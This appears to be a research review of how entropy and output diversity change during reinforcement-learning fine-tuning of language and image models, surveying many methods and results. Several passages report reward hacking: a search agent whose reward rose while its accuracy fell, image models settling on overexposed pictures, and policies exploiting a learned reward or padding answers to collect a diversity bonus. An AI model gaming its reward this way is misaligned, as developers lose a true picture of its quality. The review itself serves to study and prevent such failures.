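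Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from six algorithms at two model sizes. One algorithm, GTPO, lost almost all its entropy early but still raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 48.6 to 61.0 per cent in the smaller model and from 36.0 to 71.0 per cent in the larger. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies among the smaller models and had the best average score. They ran each setting with one random seed, and a single question is worth 3.3 points on two of the five tests, so the exact rankings are unreliable, but GTPO's gains are too large to dismiss as noise.

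Average entropy is ambiguous because it mixes successes and failures. When the reward R is a fixed function of the response Y, and p is the probability of success, entropy splits exactly into

H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y | success) + (1 − p) H(Y | failure).

A fall in policy entropy can mean that the model has stopped making varied mistakes, or that it has lost alternative correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found that per-token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones for all 12 trained models. The difference remained clear for 10 of them when the comparison was between responses to the same questions. Part of the usual fall therefore probably happens because the model makes fewer errors.

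Chen and colleagues cite work that trains models to minimise their own entropy, without checking the answers, and reports substantial gains. Sharpening, which makes a model's most frequent answers even more frequent, can explain this. Suppose that on 70 per cent of questions a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and that on the rest it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. Its accuracy is 48 per cent. If it always gave its most frequent answer to each question, its accuracy would rise to 70 per cent, but it would have learned nothing new and would fail every time on the other 30 per cent.

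Training with random rewards has also raised scores, most famously in models that may have seen the test questions during pretraining. Chen and colleagues report such gains in other model families too. They do not attribute the gains to useful information from clipping or to a causal effect of lower entropy, and they find that minimising entropy is not enough to improve scores. Concentrating probability on a model's most probable answers helps only to the extent that those answers are already good.

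Low entropy can make a model worse at learning a later task, even when the harm does not show up on the first. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or with explicit entropy control did better. Preserving entropy seems to matter most when a model still has something to discover.

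### What carries over to a learned reward

The link between covariance and entropy does not depend on where the reward comes from. If a reward model gives high scores to responses that are already common, entropy falls whether or not those responses are good. The effects of clipping and rounding also apply to learned rewards, since they arise in the optimiser. Developers who see entropy collapse under a learned reward should check clipping and rounding first, because full-precision ratios are useful whatever the quality of the reward.

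Training may keep sharpening the policy for longer with a learned reward than with a verifier. Once every response in a group passes, the verifier's rewards produce no further updates from that group. A reward model's scores still differ slightly, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies those differences.

The remedies are less safe with a learned reward. Looser upper clipping lets the probability of rare responses grow faster, which is useful when a verifier supplies the reward, because a rare response that passes is usually right. With a learned reward, a rare response that scores highly may be an exploit, and the policy would adopt it faster too. Removing the KL penalty does little harm when the reward is accurate, but with a learned reward the penalty also discourages text that the reward model cannot score reliably.

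Entropy is also a less reliable warning sign. In reasoning runs the familiar failure is for entropy to fall towards zero, but in Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation runs it rose as the policy overoptimised. A rule such as keeping entropy near 0.3 nats could detect a large move in either direction, but it can't show whether the responses are good while entropy stays near that value. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it overtake a wrong majority answer.

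Cui and colleagues compare their curve with the one Gao and colleagues fitted for learned rewards, and note that a verifier removes the gap between the proxy reward and true quality. Under verified rewards, the score levels off as entropy runs out, and the main harm is wasted training. Under a learned reward, true quality peaks and then declines, so keeping enough entropy to continue training can take the policy further past the peak.

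Even a reward computed by a program can have this problem if it measures the wrong things. At one stage, Verma's search agent earned credit for its search behaviour as well as for correct answers, and its reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The fix was to give credit for behaviour only when the answer was correct, which changed the reward and not the entropy.

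## Measurements of diversity in trained models' outputs

Policy entropy counts every difference in wording, whereas users mostly care about differences in content. Suppose people ask a model whether their town should build a tram line. Policy A always says yes, but ten words in its answer each vary independently between two equally likely synonyms. Policy B gives one of two fixed answers, one for the tram line and one against, with equal probability. Policy A has 1,024 possible responses and 6.9 nats of entropy, while B has 0.69 nats. If both write 40 tokens, A has ten times B's entropy per token, even though only B's answers differ in content.

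If M is the opinion that a response Y expresses, entropy splits into

H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y | M).

All of A's entropy is in the second part and all of B's is in the first. An entropy term adds α to the objective for each nat of either part. Swapping synonyms usually lowers the reward less than voicing a less popular opinion does, so training will tend to add variety of wording first.

### Four measures

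Token entropy is the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in sampled responses. It takes little extra compute because the model already calculates these probabilities.

Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. A second network turns each response into a vector, called an embedding, and similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt. Slocum and colleagues computed cosine similarities for 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate sets of four responses for logical disagreement and for variety of content. Policy A would score low on embedding distance and on both ratings.

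For problems with checkable answers, researchers can count the distinct correct solutions among the samples, but they have to decide when two solutions differ. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response to the same question, along with a measure of overlapping word sequences. They trained one model on the more varied groups of responses and another on the less varied ones. The model trained on the more varied groups scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics tests and 2.6 points higher on tests from other fields.

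Success within k tries, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small mathematics model solved 26.5 per cent of a set of problems in one try and 81.3 per cent within 256 tries. If the model's chance of success per try were 26.5 per cent on every problem, ten tries would already solve 95 per cent of them, so its chance must be tiny on many problems. Guessing also raises pass@k. On a four-option question, random answers include the correct one within 16 tries 99 per cent of the time.

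### Variety before and after training

Later papers usually cite the result from Kirk and colleagues (2023). *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) summarises it as showing that RLHF helped models cope with inputs unlike their training data but could substantially reduce the diversity of their outputs.

Tomihari's own experiment tracked the loss of diversity during GRPO training of Pythia-2.8B, a supervised model of modest size, on scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Tomihari measured the entropy of the first token only, because that token's distribution depends on the prompt and not on anything the model has already written. In this run, the entropy fell steadily from epoch to epoch, and so did variety in meaning and style, as measured by embedding distances.

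Part of the gain in reward came from this concentration. When Tomihari drew N responses per prompt and kept the best one, the trained model's lead over the supervised model shrank as N grew. The supervised model could already write many of the high-scoring responses, but did so less often than the trained model.

Tomihari attributes the growing confidence to the network's internal features, the vectors from which it computes token scores. In Pythia, the features of different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. When features point in similar directions, rewarding a token in one context also makes it more likely in others, and since the policy chose that token, the update strengthens an existing preference. This explanation applies only when the reward is positive. GRPO gives many responses negative scores, and the same mechanism then makes their tokens less likely, so similar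 features alone do not explain why entropy falls overall.

Training stages other than reinforcement learning also reduce diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through three parallel training sequences, using 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity. In the models trained to reason at length, the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of worked reasoning. In the ordinary chat models, the DPO stage reduced diversity more. The same method had different effects depending on the earlier data, so we can learn little about the learned reward's effect by comparing a finished chat model with its base model.

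### The dispute over the cause

One common explanation for the loss of diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. Training with a KL penalty minimises D(π ‖ target), where the target is the policy that maximises the objective. This "reverse" form penalises a policy heavily for giving responses that the target rarely gives, but only lightly for omitting responses that the target gives. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes this view and adds that an entropy bonus is not enough once a policy has become confident in a poor solution.

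*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, first posted in October 2025, attributes the lack of diversity to the target distribution instead. A policy that matched this target perfectly would still lack variety, for two reasons. First, a small β magnifies differences in reward, so at β = 0.001 a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Second, no value of β changes the odds between two responses with equal rewards, so a correct solution that is 100 times less likely than another under the reference policy stays 100 times less likely. An entropy term shares the first problem but reduces the second, since with β = 0 the entropy term alone gives responses with equal rewards equal probabilities. Switching to the forward KL divergence does not solve the problem, because the target also changes and can be just as narrow.

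The paper's remedy changes the reward. It picks a good response z that the reference already favours and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

At β = 0.1, a solution y that is 100 times rarer than z under the reference model needs 0.46 more units of reward than z to be equally probable in the KL-regularised optimum. The paper reports more variety with no loss of quality on language tasks and in molecule design.

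*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. If each update treats r/π as a fixed score, the gradient is that of Σ r log π, a sum that is largest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. An outcome with twice the reward of another then occurs twice as often, rather than every time.

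These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The KL penalty opposes the collapse, as *Expected Return* argues, but at the usual small β it is too weak to keep much variety, which is the complaint of Slocum and colleagues. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms "prevent mode collapse", but only in the sense that every response keeps some probability, so even a policy that gives the minority answer once in a million tries would qualify.

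All of this describes the optimal distribution, which a real network may be unable to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem for rewards of 0 and 1, where the ideal distribution would keep the base model's relative probabilities among valid outputs and drop the invalid ones. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that if the network can't represent this distribution, a small β will push it towards one that it can represent and that produces almost only valid outputs, for example by repeating a few safe ones.

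Researchers also disagree about whether a better reward model would help. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the collapse as a separate problem from a misspecified reward, since even a correct reward may have a single best answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a form of reward hacking, in which image models settle on one style or on overexposed pictures because these score well. Both can happen, and correcting the reward would remove the overexposure but might only replace one dominant style with another.

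### Constant entropy in flow-based image models

The strongest evidence against policy entropy as a measure of variety comes from image generation. A flow-based model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many steps. During reinforcement learning, each step computes a mean from the current state and adds fresh Gaussian noise of a preset size. With d dimensions and noise variance σ², the entropy of a step is

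(d/2) log(2πe σ²).

Training changes the policy's mean, which does not appear in the formula for its entropy. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, conclude that policy entropy cannot show a loss of variety in these models. In their measurements, entropy stayed almost constant while the spread of the images fell, both in pixels and in the reward model's features.

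Outputs can become less diverse even when the entropy of each step stays the same, as an example with a one-number "image" shows. Let x₁ be a draw from a standard normal distribution, and suppose a single step produces the image x₀ = m(x₁) + 0.1ε, where m is the learned mean and ε is standard normal noise. Before training, m(x₁) = x₁, so the outputs vary widely. After training, m(x₁) = 0, so every output is close to zero. The entropy of the step, which is the entropy of x₀ given x₁, is −0.88 nats in both cases, but the entropy of x₀ over all draws of x₁ falls from 1.42 to −0.88 nats.

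The result therefore counts against per-step entropy, not against the entropy of the finished image, which Tan and colleagues consider intractable and do not compute. In a flow model, the step entropies add up to the entropy of the whole path from noise to image, and many paths can end at nearly the same picture. In text, they add up to the entropy of the response itself, because every token stays in it. Image models that generate tokens, like those of Baran and colleagues, can change their entropy for the same reason language models can.

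### Perceptual entropy

Tan and colleagues propose measuring the noise after an image encoder has processed it. At each step, they decode both the noisy sample x and the mean m into pixels, and convert these into features φ(x) and φ(m). Up to a constant, perceptual entropy is the average of

‖φ(x) − φ(m)‖² / (2σ²).

The score is large when a step's noise changes the encoder's features. It is modelled on entropy but is not the features' true entropy, and it describes the effect of one step's noise, not the distance between finished images, so the case for it is mainly empirical.

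They add the score to the reward before GRPO's normalisation, because a separate loss term made training unstable. The main experiments trained FLUX.dev, an openly available image model, on PickScore, a reward model of human preferences between images. The table also gives scores from ImageReward, a second preference model, and the average distance between images in the features of DINO, a general-purpose encoder. The perceptual runs shown here used PickScore's encoder during training, so the DINO distance checks diversity with a different encoder.

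| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.226 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Reward only | 0.243 | 1.38 | 0.54 |
| KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| Per-step entropy | 0.240 | 1.36 | 0.53 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.34 | 0.78 |

At a weight of 0.05, perceptual entropy restored three quarters of the lost distance and reduced the gain in PickScore by about a sixth. At 0.10, the images varied more than the original model's, but the gain fell by nearly half. Computing time rose by about 1 per cent.

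The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Tan and colleagues tried three weights for it but took the KL weight of 0.001 from earlier work. They also tested the method with ordinary per-step entropy in place of perceptual entropy. DINO distance was 0.61, against 0.54 for reward alone and 0.66 for the full method. Per-step entropy is constant here and should have no systematic effect, so more than half of the improvement at the weight tested seems to come from something other than perceptual entropy, perhaps the way the method adds the term to the reward.

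### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

For language models, Slocum and colleagues keep ordinary entropy but give it its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, is a version of DPO for recorded comparisons. In the notation used here, its loss is

−log σ( (α + β) log( π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) ) − β log( π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ),

which reduces to DPO at α = 0. In the experiments β was 0.1.

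In one example, when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a DPO model kept writing about a Dr Amelia and her father. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but the text broke down into non-words and fragments of code. With α = 0.1, the new method varied the doctor, the relative and the plot, and the text mostly stayed fluent.

Slocum and colleagues then paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality, using a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. For a given quality, their method produced more diversity than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine combinations, and more than a wider set of sampling methods in six. Quality still fell as α rose. At the highest values of α, embedding distance kept growing, but GPT-4o-mini rated the content as less varied.

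On mathematics problems, the value of varied outputs depended on difficulty. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more entropy lowered the chance of success on the first try. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 tries, the new method beat DPO by 10 per cent and DPO with a raised sampling temperature by 4 per cent. It needed 84 tries to match DPO's result with 128.

### Entropy subject to a minimum reward

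Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the problem round. Instead of maximising reward with a minimum for entropy, as the tuner in Soft Actor-Critic does, they maximise entropy subject to

E( r(x, y) ) ≥ R,

where R is the reward that ordinary KL-penalised training reaches. The solution is again proportional to exp(λr), the softmax with α = 1/λ. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from the reference policy.

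In practice, offline training does not use the constraint directly. Pan and colleagues choose λ by hand, with α = 0.004 in the main runs, and minimise −log σ( α log π(y⁺) − α log π(y⁻) ). Çağatan and Akgün derived SimPO from this loss, adding length normalisation and a margin. The QEMPO-KL loss has the same form as Slocum and colleagues' loss, with α = 0.004 and β = 0.01.

The table below covers four models trained on recorded comparisons. Each cell gives diversity, averaged over vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, followed by a quality score out of 10 from GPT-4o on the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

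| Model | Before training | KL penalty | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

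QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than KL-penalised training on all four models and scored at least as well on quality, though on the two larger models the quality difference is within the variation between runs. The other two methods lost quality on both Llama models. Pan and colleagues attribute the instability of Soft Preference Learning to its separate weights, but QEMPO-KL separates its weights in the same way, so the gap between those two columns must come from the coefficients or other settings.

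Online training on mathematics, with checked answers, was less stable. Entropy rose too far and reward dropped sharply, because the policy could improve its objective on questions it got wrong by becoming more random. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers stabilised training. First-try accuracy then stayed close to that of KL-penalised training, and the advantage over KL-penalised training grew with the number of tries.

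### Differential smoothing

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, build a similar distinction into the reward. They trace the loss of variety partly to limited sampling, because a correct solution that the model rarely produces may never be sampled, and training then reinforces only the common ones. The second bias they name is that common solutions gain more probability in absolute terms. But if every correct solution earns its reward, their probabilities all grow by the same factor and stay in the same proportions, so missed samples account for more of the lost variety.

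Their method adds −γ₁ log π(y) to the GRPO score of a correct response and γ₂ log π(y) to that of a wrong one. In the Countdown experiments γ₁ was 0.03, so a correct response with a log-probability of −40 gained 1.2, twice as much as one at −20. Among wrong responses, the rarer ones lose more, which discourages the policy from spreading out over errors. (The theorem behind the method states its diversity inequality the wrong way round for the paper's own definition.)

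For comparison, Gai and colleagues also tested an ordinary entropy bonus on all responses. It helped on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but hurt on MATH500, a set of competition problems. An entropy penalty hurt on Countdown and helped on MATH500. They relate this difference between the tasks to the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem.

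| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus on pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0 |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4 |

The direction of the results agrees with the counting argument, in which good responses need a smaller reward advantage when there are more of them, but four tasks that differ in many ways can't establish a rule.

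Differential smoothing outperformed plain GRPO on both Countdown and MATH500. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, it raised first-try accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Plain GRPO had lost variety in training, since it scored 9.5 points higher than the untrained model on the first try but 3.8 points lower at 8,192 tries. Differential smoothing scored higher than the untrained model on both measures, by 12.7 points on the first try and 1.6 points at 8,192 tries.

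The method depends on knowing which responses are correct. With a learned reward, developers would need a cut-off score instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards diversity only above a quality threshold, which is set for each prompt using a frozen reference policy. The threshold is meant to stop models from getting the bonus by switching languages, padding their answers or going off topic. This works only if such responses get low quality scores.
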